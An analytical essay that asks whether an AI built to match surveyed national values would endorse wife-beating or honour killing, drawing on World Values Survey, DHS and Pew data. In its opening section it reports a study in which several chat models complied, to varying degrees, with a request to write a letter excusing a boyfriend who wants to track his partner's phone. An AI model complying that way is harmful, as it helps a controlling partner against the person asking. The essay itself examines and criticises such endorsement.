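# When National Majorities Endorse Rights Violations: A Test for AI Built to Represent Public Values

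## Value surveys and the idea of an AI that represents a population

Chatbots give opinions as well as facts, and people disagree about whose opinions they should give. One proposal is that an AI system should express the values of the people it serves, as recorded in opinion surveys. Researchers usually take those values from the World Values Survey (WVS), a long questionnaire that has reached more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* by the Policy Institute at King's. In one part, respondents rate a list of actions, including "for a man to beat his wife", from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

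Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave that item to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, which chose "never justified". So did 91% of respondents in New Zealand. In Tajikistan only 23% did, and most people there chose an answer between never and always. GPT-3.5 is old now, but the best newer assistants do not seem to have moved toward the Tajik answer. In a related test, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, gave seven recent models a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She asks for help writing a letter that takes all the blame for her having objected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in all nine languages of the study. The other five complied to varying degrees, most often in Chinese.

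An assistant that matched Tajik opinion would have to answer the WVS item differently from GPT-3.5. It would be a *representative AI*, a system whose builders intend its expressed values to match those of a population, usually as surveys measure them. Researchers in *cultural alignment* measure how well a model's answers match those of a country or culture and try to improve the match.

### Why people want representative AI

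The programme responds to a complaint that existing models mostly represent people in rich Western countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared the answers of models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with those of World Values Survey respondents in 66 countries on 144 questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. Although DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its model was not especially close to Chinese respondents, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from the large amount of English and Spanish text online.

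"Rich and Western" is a rough label, though. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's closeness to a country correlated much more strongly with how democratic the country is (a rank correlation of 0.42) than with how rich it is (0.17). Mongolia was surprisingly close to DeepSeek-R1. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted WVS respondents into five types using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, such as power and self-direction. It found that current models were closest to a type that makes up about a tenth of respondents and is most common in South America and Eastern Europe. The geographic pattern is therefore less simple than the label suggests, but the complaint still holds because the models resemble some people much more than others.

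Liu and colleagues worry that a few countries' opinions could dominate systems that the whole world uses. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, present another argument, based on disagreement, but reject its conclusion. Developers commonly train models on ratings from human annotators and treat disagreement among them as noise to average away, which settles whose values win without anyone openly deciding it. If humanity does not agree, the argument goes, perhaps the system should follow the diversity of values that people actually hold. Kazeev and Phan accept part of this and call advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age.

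### What it means to match a population

*Distribution matching* means giving each answer as often as the surveyed population gives it. If 55% of a country answers yes and 45% answers no, the model answers yes 55 times in 100. *Majority matching* means always giving the most common answer, so for the same country the model answers yes every time. When a question has many options, the most common answer can have well under half of the responses. In *cultural prompting*, which can be used with either rule, the user or developer instructs the model to answer as a person from a named country would. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a cultural prompt written in English raised GPT-5's match with Chinese respondents from 0.835 to 0.895.

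Much of the literature uses terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which calls distribution matching "distributional pluralism" and steering a model toward one chosen perspective "steerable pluralism." *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies cultural alignment as steerable pluralism. The *Roadmap* also defines Overton pluralism, in which the model presents every reasonable answer to a question instead of picking one.

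Liu and colleagues' score shows what "match" amounts to in practice. For each question they take the share of a country's respondents who chose each option, and the shares that the model gives. They then compute the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the average number of steps along the answer scale that the model's answers would have to move in order to reproduce the country's. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so:

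alignment = the average, over all questions, of 1 − W / (N − 1)

Suppose a country splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options, and a model always picks the first. To match the country, 30% of its answers would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three, which averages 1.0 step. Dividing that average by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.67.

Because this score averages 144 questions, no single question can shift it by more than 1/144, or about 0.007. A model could therefore match a country almost perfectly overall while flatly contradicting it about wife-beating, and a developer who looked only at the average would not notice. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns more generally against mistaking high representativeness scores for genuine alignment.

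### Reporting and endorsing

A model can *report* a population's belief, or it can *endorse* the belief by giving it as its own answer or advice. It would be reporting if it gave a student the survey result that "most respondents in Tajikistan did not choose 'never justified'," and endorsing if its answer to a woman in Dushanbe was that her husband may hit her. Hardly anyone objects to accurate reporting, so any problem with representative AI lies in endorsement.

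Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models under different framings. They told the model which country the user came from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. Asking for a prediction cut the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the real survey answers from 0.343 to 0.270. Role-play reduced it to 0.313, and mentioning the user's country reduced it to 0.336. Two of the other three models were also closest when predicting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near 0.29 with every framing.

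When a model predicts how a population would answer a survey, it is clearly reporting what others think. Role-play is harder to classify because the model speaks in the first person, but as a character it was told to play. A good score under cultural prompting therefore doesn't show what the model would tell a user who asked for its own view.

Some users would not accept an AI that only reports views as representing them. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Arabic-speaking annotators graded chatbot answers for cultural appropriateness and disagreed on political and religious questions. Some gave credit for covering several viewpoints evenly, while others marked the same text down because they wanted a mainstream Arab-Islamic position and read the detached tone as a Western liberal frame.

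### The surveys and their dates

Wave 7 of the WVS, the latest complete round, ran mainly from 2017 to 2022 and surveyed more than 1,000 people from the general population in each country. National teams draw random samples within population groups and translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks as a first language. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, counted 45,995 men and 51,130 women in the data. According to the European Values Study's notice of *new dataset versions*, the last update, in April 2024, added India (2023) and Uzbekistan (2022). Wife-beating is item Q189, and homosexuality is Q182 on the same list, as *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) shows.

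Wave 8 of the World Values Survey (WVS) is under way, but the international results do not appear to be out. The World Values Survey (2025) announced that the wave had begun in January 2024, starting with Canada and Thailand, and that it hoped to cover more than 80 countries. National teams get their data early, and some have published it. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, for example, released Greece's 2025 results in spring 2026. In October 2026 the WVS's European partner, the European Values Study, was still collecting data in some countries and due to start in others as late as 2027, according to its *Survey 2026* (2025). The WVS data pages listed only waves 1 to 7 in April 2026, and two papers from September 2026, *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) and *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), still use wave 7. Anyone who matches a model to the WVS today is therefore mostly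 using answers that are four to nine years old.

The main source on honour killing and apostasy is older and narrower. *The World's Muslims* (2013), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, draws on more than 38,000 face-to-face interviews conducted in 39 countries from 2008 to 2012. Pew interviewed only Muslims, who make up nearly all of Egypt's population but less than a fifth of Uganda's or Cameroon's, so a figure for "Muslims in Uganda" does not show what Ugandans in general think. Some of the results, including those on the death penalty for leaving Islam, cover only Muslims who want sharia (Islamic law) as the law of the land.

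The Demographic and Health Surveys are national household surveys, mostly in poorer countries, of women of childbearing age and often of men too. Interviewers ask whether wife-beating is acceptable in specific situations. *Determinants of Women's Attitude towards Intimate Partner Violence* (2021) lists the five used in Bangladesh in 2014: the wife goes out without telling her husband, neglects the children, argues with him, refuses sex or burns the food. About 29% of the women accepted a beating in at least one of these situations and under 2% in all five, so the apparent level of support depends heavily on which figure a writer quotes. Survey dates differ by country, and the results of India's most recent round came out in 2021.

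Afrobarometer interviews adult citizens of African countries every few years, most recently in a round that began in 2024. Zhou and colleagues mention it as one of the regional alternatives to the WVS.

### The standard for a rights violation

Calling a majority's answer wrong requires a standard other than the opinion of a different majority. One such standard is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. By this standard, a *rights violation* is conduct or law that breaches the declaration or the treaties that states later based on it.

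An opinion is therefore never itself a violation. Someone who tells an interviewer that homosexuality is immoral has breached nobody's rights, and Article 19 protects the right to say it. A law that jails people for homosexuality does violate their rights. Whether a survey answer endorses a violation depends on the conduct it approves.

| Practice | Articles of the UDHR that it breaches |
|---|---|
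| A husband beats his wife | 3 (security of person), 5 (no cruel or degrading treatment), 16 (equal rights during marriage) |
| A family kills one of its members for honour | 3 (right to life), and 7 (equal protection of the law) where courts go easy on the killers |
| The state punishes homosexuality | 2 and 7 (no discrimination), 12 (privacy) |
| The state executes people for leaving Islam | 3 (right to life), 18 (freedom of religion, including freedom to change it) |

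Some rows match the declaration more closely than others. The declaration does not mention sexual orientation, so the case against criminal punishment relies on later interpretation, notably *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), in which the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men breached the right to privacy. Wife-beating and honour killing are private acts, while human rights law mainly binds states, so the state breaches it by failing to protect the victim or punish the offender. Apostasy is the case the text covers most clearly, and also the one that a government contested at the time. Saudi Arabia abstained from the 1948 vote, partly over the freedom to change religion. Forty-eight countries voted in favour, none voted against and eight abstained.

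Beatings and killings clearly violate rights, but some cases are borderline. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* reports that two co-authors checked 150 model answers against the declaration by hand. They agreed on 88% and disagreed mainly about gender equality and discrimination. One disagreement was over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights.

### The argument

1. A representative AI gives, as its own answer, the answer that the surveyed population gives.
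2. On some questions, the surveyed answer of some populations endorses a serious wrong.
3. So on those questions, an AI that represents those populations endorses a serious wrong.
4. So either matching a population is not enough to make an AI's values acceptable, or the AI should endorse the wrong.

Kazeev and Phan come closest to making this argument in print. They write that where most people reject homosexuality, a locally faithful system must either accommodate that view or override it. They see "no neutral pluralistic middle option at the level of substance", and they would override the view.

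One true case is enough for the argument to succeed. A model that matches the majority endorses a wrong only when that is the most popular answer, but a model that matches the distribution of answers will endorse it some of the time even if only a minority of people do.

Supporters of cultural alignment can deny premise 1. They can say that representing a population only ever meant reporting its values, or that it was meant only for questions on which reasonable people differ, which don't include whether to violate rights.

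Premise 2 contains a factual claim and a moral claim, and a critic could reject either. The factual claim is that the respondents really approve of the practice and represent the population. However, "something in between" on the WVS scale covers everything from 2 to 9, and a person who answers 2 barely approves. The moral claim is that beating a wife or executing an apostate is wrong even where most people accept it. A moral relativist, who holds that right and wrong depend on a society's own norms, would deny that, and so would anyone who rejects the declaration as a standard.

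Someone could also accept both premises and still conclude that the AI should give the majority's answer, because a people has the right to set its own norms. Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. A survey is also a weaker basis for setting norms than a vote. The respondents in Tajikistan who chose a number between 1 and 10 had no debate beforehand, and nobody told them that a machine might one day base its advice on their answers.

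## Wife-beating in the World Values Survey and household health surveys

Whether a majority anywhere accepts wife-beating depends partly on how one counts the answers. Item Q189 of the World Values Survey labels only the two ends of its 1-to-10 scale, so respondents decide for themselves what a 2 or a 6 means.

The World Values Survey (2024) publishes how many people in each country chose each answer. The table shows the wave 7 counts for ten countries as percentages. These percentages are not weighted to correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents, so official national estimates may differ a little.

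| Country and year | 1 ("never") | Anything above 1 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia, 2021 | 92.3% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| Cyprus, 2019 | 88.9% | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| United States, 2017 | 86.9% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 72.9% | 27.1% | 1.2% |
| Pakistan, 2018 | 71.0% | 26.6% | 7.4% |
| Tunisia, 2019 | 65.4% | 34.3% | 6.1% |
| Czechia, 2022 | 63.8% | 35.8% | 6.7% |
| Iraq, 2018 | 47.9% | 52.1% | 11.8% |
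| Philippines, 2019 | 46.6% | 53.3% | 22.5% |
| Tajikistan, 2020 | 22.7% | 77.3% | 3.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report 91% for New Zealand, which would place it just below Armenia. The ranking doesn't split simply between Western and other countries. Armenians reject wife-beating more often than Americans do, and Pakistanis more often than Czechs. The mostly Catholic Philippines has the largest share of respondents on the approving half of the scale.

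### How the coding makes or removes a majority

Tajikistan shows the problem most clearly. Of the 1,200 people interviewed there, 272 chose 1, 598 chose 2, 180 chose 3 and 109 chose 4 or 5. Only 41 chose 6 to 9, and nobody chose 10. If every answer above 1 counts as acceptance, 77% of the sample accepts wife-beating. If acceptance starts at 3, the figure is 27.5%. If it starts at 6, where the upper half of the scale begins, the figure is 3.4%, about the same as in the United States.

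The choice of cut-off also changes which countries look worst. Tajikistan ranks first in the table when every answer above 1 counts as acceptance, and sixth when only 6 to 10 counts. Iraq's 52.1% may not be a majority, since a sample of 1,200 has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With a cut-off at 3, none of the ten countries has an accepting majority.

The widest definition produces the most striking headlines. MPR News' *Alarming number of women think spousal abuse is sometimes OK* used the 2010–2014 wave and reported that 96% of women in Rwanda say the practice "can be justified", compared with about two-thirds in India and South Africa and one in ten in the United States. The American figure is close to the 12% who chose anything above 1 in 2017, so the journalists were probably counting the same way.

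There is a case for each cut-off. Human rights law makes no exception for occasional beatings, so only "never" fully agrees with it, which is a reason to count every answer above 1. But in ordinary speech, someone who rates an action one step from "never" does not accept it. It is unclear why half the Tajik sample chose 2. They may have had rare circumstances in mind, or some of them may just dislike choosing the end of a scale. Their ratings of other actions on the list, such as stealing, could show whether they generally avoid 1. As it stands, the Tajik result supports the claim that most respondents would not rule out wife-beating completely, but not the claim that most of them approve of it.

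This makes Tajikistan weaker evidence against representative AI than its 23% suggests, and the Philippines stronger evidence. In the Philippines, 107 people (8.9%) chose "always justifiable". The most common answer was still "never" there and in every other country in the table except Tajikistan, so majority matching would usually reproduce that answer.

Labelling every answer removes some of the uncertainty. Afrobarometer (2021) interviewers in Kenya also asked about wife-beating, but let respondents choose between always, sometimes and never justified. In a later Kenyan round, from Afrobarometer (2025), 6.6% answered "always" and 11% "sometimes". Readers don't have to guess what a 2 means, although "sometimes" doesn't specify when respondents think wife-beating is justified.

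### Five reasons for a beating

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) specify five possible reasons for a beating, from going out without telling the husband to burning the food, and respondents agree or disagree with each one separately. UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys use the same five. The usual headline figure counts everyone who agrees with at least one reason. Our World in Data's *Share of women who believe a husband is justified in beating his* (2025) charts this figure for women aged 15 to 49.

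By that measure, very large majorities have accepted wife-beating in some countries. *Global trends in men's and women's acceptance of intimate partner violence, 1999–2022* (Bergenfeld, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined 473 surveys of 4.37 million women and 1.22 million men in 83 low- and middle-income countries. The highest figure for women was 92%, in Guinea in 2012, and the highest for men was 85%, in Timor-Leste in 2009. The lowest were 1.6% of women in Serbia and 1.9% of men in Cuba, both in 2019. The two highest figures are well over a decade old, but they are better evidence of majority acceptance than anything in the WVS table because the respondents agreed that a husband would be justified in beating his wife for a stated reason.

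The "at least one reason" measure also doesn't show which reasons people accept. In India's 2019–21 survey, no single reason had majority support. *The role of community-level men's and women's inequitable gender norms* reports that 28.7% of married women and 23.1% of men accepted beating a wife for neglecting the house or children, but only about 12% of each group accepted it for refusing sex.

The most widely accepted reason in India was disrespect to the in-laws, at about 33% for both sexes. The five standard DHS reasons include neither this nor infidelity. Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2026), in *Trends in the acceptability and prevalence of intimate partner violence*, note that infidelity is the most commonly accepted justification in many places, so they treat the DHS figures as a lower bound. Interviewers in India did ask about a wife suspected of being unfaithful, and 25% of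 men and 21% of women accepted a beating for that reason.

The wording also varies between countries. Some versions of the UNICEF question, including those that IPUMS's *Questionnaire Text* reproduces for Kosovo and Kyrgyzstan, begin with the statement that "sometimes a husband is annoyed or angered by things that his wife does." Bergenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which such differences in preamble and phrasing accounted for a significant part of the variation between countries. A gap of a few points between two countries may therefore come from the questionnaire.

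### What respondents have in mind

Even when a question gives a reason for the beating, respondents have to imagine the circumstances. "She goes out without telling him" could describe a woman who went dancing or one who rushed to a hospital. Tsai, Kakuhikire and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring personal beliefs and perceived norms about intimate partner violence*, tested how much this affects respondents' answers. They tried to interview every adult in Nyakabare, a rural parish in south-western Uganda, and reached 1,334 people in 2014 and 2015. Each person heard one of three versions of the questions, chosen at random.

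The first version was close to the DHS wording and gave little context. In the second, the wife deliberately broke the rule by going out without asking to visit friends or relatives "just for fun". In the third, she had a good excuse, because she learned while her husband was at work that her mother was very ill, and she went to her parents' home and stayed the night. The table shows the share of people who agreed that the husband would be justified in hitting or beating her.

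| What the wife does | Little context | On purpose | With an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out without permission | 23% | 41% | 21% |
| Neglects the children | 21% | 62% | 13% |
| Argues in public | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Refuses sex | 17% | 38% | 14% |
| Does not have his meal ready on time | 32% | 67% | 10% |

With the DHS-style wording, which gives little context, no reason for beating a wife came near majority support. When the question said she had acted on purpose, three of the five reasons did get majority support. On average, people accepted a beating in 1.26 of the five situations with the DHS-style wording, 2.74 when the wife acted on purpose and 0.77 when she had an excuse. Adding a sentence to the question could change whether a researcher found an accepting majority in the same parish.

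Tsai and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for judging which version is the most accurate. Adding details to the story raised acceptance much more than it lowered it, and 21% still thought a man could beat his wife for spending the night with her sick mother, barely below the 23% who approved when no explanation was given. The results therefore don't establish that real acceptance is low and that surveys inflate it. The study covers a single parish, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the versions were assigned at random, which shows that the added details caused the differences.

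For *Justification of intimate partner violence in rural Bangladesh* (2011), Schuler, Lenzi and Yount held group discussions and cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question and arrived at their answer. More participants justified violence once the interviewer supplied context, and the researchers concluded that the DHS questions may understate how many people condone it.

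An earlier Bangladeshi study seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Women's acceptance of intimate partner violence within marriage in rural Bangladesh* began with a 2002 survey in six villages, in which an extremely high proportion of women called a husband's violence acceptable. It then drew on 110 in-depth interviews and 14 small group discussions. Most of the abused women had resigned themselves to a certain amount of violence but did not condone it. Many said violent husbands should be punished, and some wanted harsh punishment.

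The two studies are compatible. "Acceptable" can mean either "right" or "something a wife has to put up with", and a yes-or-no question cannot separate the two meanings. Some people may also answer a different question from the one asked. Tsai and colleagues, summarising the Bangladeshi work, mention respondents who answered yes but seemed to be describing what their neighbours think or deciding which spouse was to blame.

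It is also unclear how severe a beating people picture. In another study in rural Uganda, described in J-PAL's *A Mass Media Intervention to Reduce Violence Against Women in Rural Uganda*, 31% of respondents said a husband is justified in beating a wife who disobeys him. Only 5% of that group, or under 2% of everyone, condoned anything worse than slapping. Men interviewed for *How social norms contribute to physical violence among ever-partnered women in Uganda* drew a similar line. One said husbands beat "to discipline" and not to hurt, and that a beating that draws blood or breaks a hand is no longer discipline. These limits narrow what the respondents endorse, but even a slap violates a wife's right to security of person under human rights law.

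### What women's own answers show

In most of the countries that Bergenfeld and colleagues studied, women accept wife-beating more often than men do. Among the 56 countries with comparable data for both sexes, men were consistently more accepting only in Armenia and Albania. Someone who thinks an AI assistant should match a population's values might see this as important support for their view, because if wives themselves accept the practice, an assistant that rejects it is overruling the people it is meant to protect.

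Part of the gap may reflect differences in what men and women are willing to tell an interviewer. Kilgallen, Schaffnit and colleagues asked 317 married couples in north-western Tanzania for their views, and also asked each wife what her husband believed. Women were more accepting of wife-beating than men when everyone reported their own opinions, but men appeared more accepting when the researchers used the wives' reports of their husbands' opinions instead. The researchers think the wives' reports are closer to the truth, because men have a reason to hide unpopular views. That is plausible, though a wife may also infer her husband's beliefs from how he treats her, and a man can hit his wife while thinking it wrong.

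List experiments, which hide individual answers, give some support to this explanation. One group says how many statements on a list they agree with, without saying which ones, and another group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. *Measuring Hidden Support for Physical Intimate Partner Violence* used this method with 647 people in south-central Ethiopia. Among men, estimated support was 62% for those with under three years of schooling and 14% for those with more. Among women, it was 29% and 20%. Weighting the groups by size gives roughly 32% of men and 26% of women, whereas women usually report more support than men. The groups were small, so the gap between those two totals may be due to chance.

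Women who accept beatings are disproportionately women whose husbands beat them. *Associations of attitudes and social norms with experiences of intimate partner violence* reports that in rural Niger, the odds of reporting violence were about three times as high for wives who accepted it in at least one situation. Husbands' acceptance did not predict whether wives reported violence. The direction of cause is uncertain. Women may come to accept what they cannot escape, or women who accept violence may be less able to prevent it or leave. *A Survey Experiment of Women's Attitudes About Intimate Partner Violence Against Women* (Yount, Halim and colleagues, 2012) suggests that high rates of acceptance may also come from pressure on women to adopt such views and pressure to give interviewers the approved answer.

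Women's endorsement of wife-beating shows what many wives say and expect, but it is poor evidence that they would choose it under better conditions. Even sincere endorsement has limited moral force, because a woman who agrees that a husband may hit his wife for arguing might be accepting that treatment for herself, but she can't accept it on behalf of her neighbour.

### How quickly the answers change

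The answers have also changed quickly. Rachael Pierotti, a sociologist, compared DHS results from 26 countries and found that rejection of wife-beating grew in 23 of them between 2003 and 2008, according to the University of Michigan's *Pierotti finds shift in global attitudes on intimate partner violence*. She attributed the shift to the spread of ideas about women's rights, since rising incomes and urban growth could not account for it. The University of Michigan's *Dramatic changes in global attitudes toward domestic violence* reports that the change showed up in every age group. Younger people replacing older ones therefore cannot fully explain it, and adults must have been changing their answers.

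The decline continued in newer data but slowed. Vartanova and colleagues used surveys from 1999 to 2024 of people who are or have been married, and found that acceptance fell in 44 of 47 countries among women and in 33 of 37 among men, by an average of about 1.3 percentage points a year. In 21 of the countries that Pierotti studied, acceptance among women fell by an average of 1.82 points a year up to 2010 and 0.91 points a year from 2011. Bergenfeld and colleagues report proportional declines of 6.8% a year for women and 3.8% for men, which can't be compared directly with percentage points. If 40% of women in a country accept wife-beating, a 6.8% annual decline lowers that share by 2.7 points in the first year and by less in each later one.

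These averages hide big differences. In Eswatini, the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 27.6% in 2010 to 19.9% in 2014 (*Women's socioeconomic status and attitudes toward intimate partner violence in Eswatini*). In India, Shreemoyee, Roychowdhury and Dhamija (2025) describe a noticeable but slow decline over 15 years.

Acceptance of wife-beating has risen in some countries. Bergenfeld and colleagues found increases among women in Chad, Indonesia, Madagascar, Turkmenistan and Colombia, and among men in Madagascar, Senegal, Guinea-Bissau, Pakistan, the Maldives and Montenegro. Madagascar is the only country on both lists. Men's rate of rejection there had already fallen by 17% in Pierotti's data, according to Pacific Standard's *In Zambia, Cambodia, Nigeria, Domestic Violence Is Less and Less OK*. In Montenegro acceptance grew faster among younger men than older ones, so the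 next generation won't necessarily be more liberal. Vartanova and colleagues note that most of their data predate the most intense phase of organised campaigns against "gender ideology", and that the decline in acceptance may not continue.

People may have changed what they tell interviewers more than what they believe. If so, violence would not necessarily have fallen along with acceptance. Vartanova and colleagues found that the two tended to fall together across 32 countries, but the correlation was moderate (0.35) and its confidence interval just reached zero. Bergenfeld and colleagues compared their own results with another study of violence and found that physical violence had decreased in every country where acceptance had increased. The evidence that private beliefs have changed as much as public answers is therefore fairly weak. This matters to a developer who matches a model to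 survey answers, because the model would copy only the public answers.

If the developer uses wave 7, the answers are now mostly four to nine years old. With acceptance of wife-beating falling by 1.3 points a year, they would overstate current acceptance by roughly 5 to 12 points. At that rate, a country at 55% would lose its accepting majority in about four years, and Iraq's 52.1% in 2018 would have fallen below half by 2020. These figures are only illustrative, since the rate comes from a different question and mostly from other countries, but they show that a narrow majority may last only a few years.

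An assistant with outdated values might also slow the change. If Pierotti is right that attitudes shifted because people encountered new ideas about women's rights, then whether people encounter such ideas will depend partly on widely used chatbots. A chatbot that matched Guinean women's answers from 2012 would tell users that a husband is sometimes justified in beating his wife, even if Guineans had since changed their minds.

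A supporter of representative AI could reasonably ask for more frequent surveys, which would fix the delay but not change the values that the surveys record. A model that tracked opinion in Madagascar without delay would have become more accepting of wife-beating over the period that Bergenfeld and colleagues studied.

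## Killing for family honour in Pew's survey of Muslims

People who tell an interviewer that a husband may beat his wife might be thinking of a slap, but a question about killing leaves no doubt about how severe the violence is. BBC News' *The Arab world in seven charts* uses the term "honour killing" for cases where people kill a relative, usually a woman, whom they accuse of disgracing the family.

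In 2011 and 2012, Pew Research Center asked Muslims in 23 countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, about killing for family honour. Interviewers said that some people think family members are justified in ending a woman's life to protect the family's honour if she has premarital sex or commits adultery. They then asked whether the respondent personally felt that this was often, sometimes, rarely or never justified. They also asked about killing a man for the same reasons. Asking for a personal view makes people less likely to describe what their neighbours think, as some seem to have done in the Bangladeshi research on wife-beating, but opening with "some people think" may make it easier to agree.

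In 14 of the 23 countries, at least half of Muslims said that killing an accused woman is never justified. Kazakhstan had the highest share, at 84%. The table shows the answers in the other nine countries and in Uzbekistan. An asterisk marks the three countries where Pew changed the question.

| Killing a woman is... | Often justified | Sometimes | Rarely | Never | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
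| Afghanistan* | 37% | 23% | 14% | 24% | 3% |
| Iraq* | 44% | 16% | 11% | 22% | 7% |
| Jordan | 21% | 20% | 23% | 34% | 1% |
| Lebanon | 23% | 18% | 11% | 45% | 4% |
| Pakistan | 31% | 10% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| Egypt | 18% | 20% | 23% | 31% | 7% |
| Palestinian territories | 27% | 10% | 11% | 44% | 7% |
| Bangladesh | 15% | 21% | 23% | 34% | 7% |
| Tajikistan | 12% | 13% | 19% | 49% | 7% |
| Uzbekistan* | 2% | 10% | 21% | 60% | 7% |

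Afghanistan and Iraq were the only countries where a majority, 60% in each, chose "often" or "sometimes". "Often" was the most common answer in both, while "never" was the most common in the other 21 countries. Pew averaged about 1,000 interviews per country, so 60% is safely above half. Nearly everyone in Afghanistan and Iraq is Muslim, so the 60% figures roughly describe the whole population. These results are therefore stronger evidence of majority endorsement than any result from the World Values Survey's wife-beating question, whose middle answers have no labels.

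### The altered question

In Afghanistan, Iraq and Uzbekistan, interviewers asked about a woman, or a man, who "brings dishonor" to the family, without mentioning sex. The Afghan and Iraqi majorities therefore come from the altered question. Pew discloses the change in a note under the results, but its executive summary describes these majorities as condoning the killing of women for "engaging in premarital sex or adultery".

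It is hard to tell which way the change pushed the answers. Dishonour is broader than adultery, and a respondent might include running away from home or marrying against the family's wishes. Someone who would accept a killing for adultery but not for these might choose "sometimes" instead of "often". But a respondent might also think of the worst dishonour they can imagine, and approve of a killing they would have rejected if the interviewer had mentioned premarital sex. In Tsai and colleagues' Ugandan experiment, participants were more likely to accept beating when told that a wife had deliberately broken a specific rule, so vague wording can also make acceptance look lower than it is.

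The altered wording doesn't produce a high figure by itself. In Uzbekistan, where interviewers used it, 12% of Muslims chose "often" or "sometimes" for a woman, compared with 16% in Kyrgyzstan and 25% in Tajikistan, where interviewers did mention sex.

Jordan allows another rough comparison. Cambridge researchers surveyed about 850 students in Amman, and a third said that killing a woman to preserve family honour is justified, according to The Conversation's *Jordan’s youth think honour killings are just, study shows*. Al-Bab's *Young Jordanians back 'honour' killings* (2013) describes the victim as a daughter, sister or wife who has "dishonoured" or shamed the family, which is close to Pew's altered wording. With the standard wording, 41% of Jordanian Muslims told Pew that such a killing was often or sometimes justified. Teenagers in the capital may differ from Jordanian adults, so this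 is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the vaguer wording inflates approval. Pew did not ask both versions in any country, so the effect in Afghanistan and Iraq is unknown.

Most Afghan and Iraqi Muslims in Pew's survey said that killing a woman who dishonours her family was at least sometimes justified. This is enough for the argument against representative AI, since a family has no more right to kill a woman for dishonouring it than for adultery. It seems likely that most would also accept killing her for adultery, because many people would treat adultery as an obvious example of dishonour, but the results don't establish this. They also don't establish that Iraqis are more accepting than Jordanians, who answered a different question. Among the 20 countries where Pew used the standard wording, the highest share choosing "often" or "sometimes" was 41%, in Jordan, Lebanon and Pakistan.

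### How to count "rarely justified"

In Pew's data, a majority accepts honour killing in two countries, and fewer than half reject it outright in nine. The second count is higher because some people chose "rarely" or gave no answer.

If "rarely" counts as acceptance, majorities in six countries accept killing for family honour: Afghanistan (74%), Iraq (71%), Jordan (64%), Egypt (61%), Bangladesh (59%) and Lebanon (52%, too close to half to be certain). In Pakistan, 46% accept the killing of an accused woman in at least rare cases and 45% reject it completely, so neither side has a majority. Neither side has a majority in the Palestinian territories or Tajikistan either.

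Taken literally, a person who says that killing is rarely justified believes that some killings are justified. The right to life has no exception for rare cases of family honour, and these respondents could have chosen "never". But someone might also choose "rarely" to express strong disapproval without making an absolute statement. "Rarely" should therefore count against any claim that a population rejects honour killing, but not towards a claim that the population accepts it. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-Ten Pakistanis say honor killing of women can be at least sometimes justified* also leaves "rarely" out of its headline figure, which matches the 41% who chose "often" or "sometimes".

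Egyptian answers about men show how much the choice can matter. When the accused was a man, 4% of Egyptian Muslims said "often", 8% "sometimes", 45% "rarely" and 41% "never". The share who accept killing him is 57% if "rarely" counts as acceptance and 12% if it doesn't.

### Men and women accused of the same act

In Jordan, 81% of Muslims said that killing an accused man is never justified, but only 34% said so about an accused woman. This 47-point gap is by far the largest in the survey. Jordanians heard the standard wording for both, so the altered question cannot explain the difference.

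| Country | "Never", woman | "Never", man | "Often" or "sometimes", woman | "Often" or "sometimes", man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 34% | 81% | 41% | 5% |
| Egypt | 31% | 41% | 38% | 12% |
| Iraq* | 22% | 33% | 60% | 38% |
| Pakistan | 45% | 48% | 41% | 34% |
| Afghanistan* | 24% | 24% | 60% | 59% |
| Uzbekistan* | 60% | 46% | 12% | 28% |

Most of the Jordanians who accept killing a woman for sex outside marriage would spare a man who did the same, so they evidently do not think the act itself deserves death. Their answers conflict with equal protection of the law as well as with the right to life.

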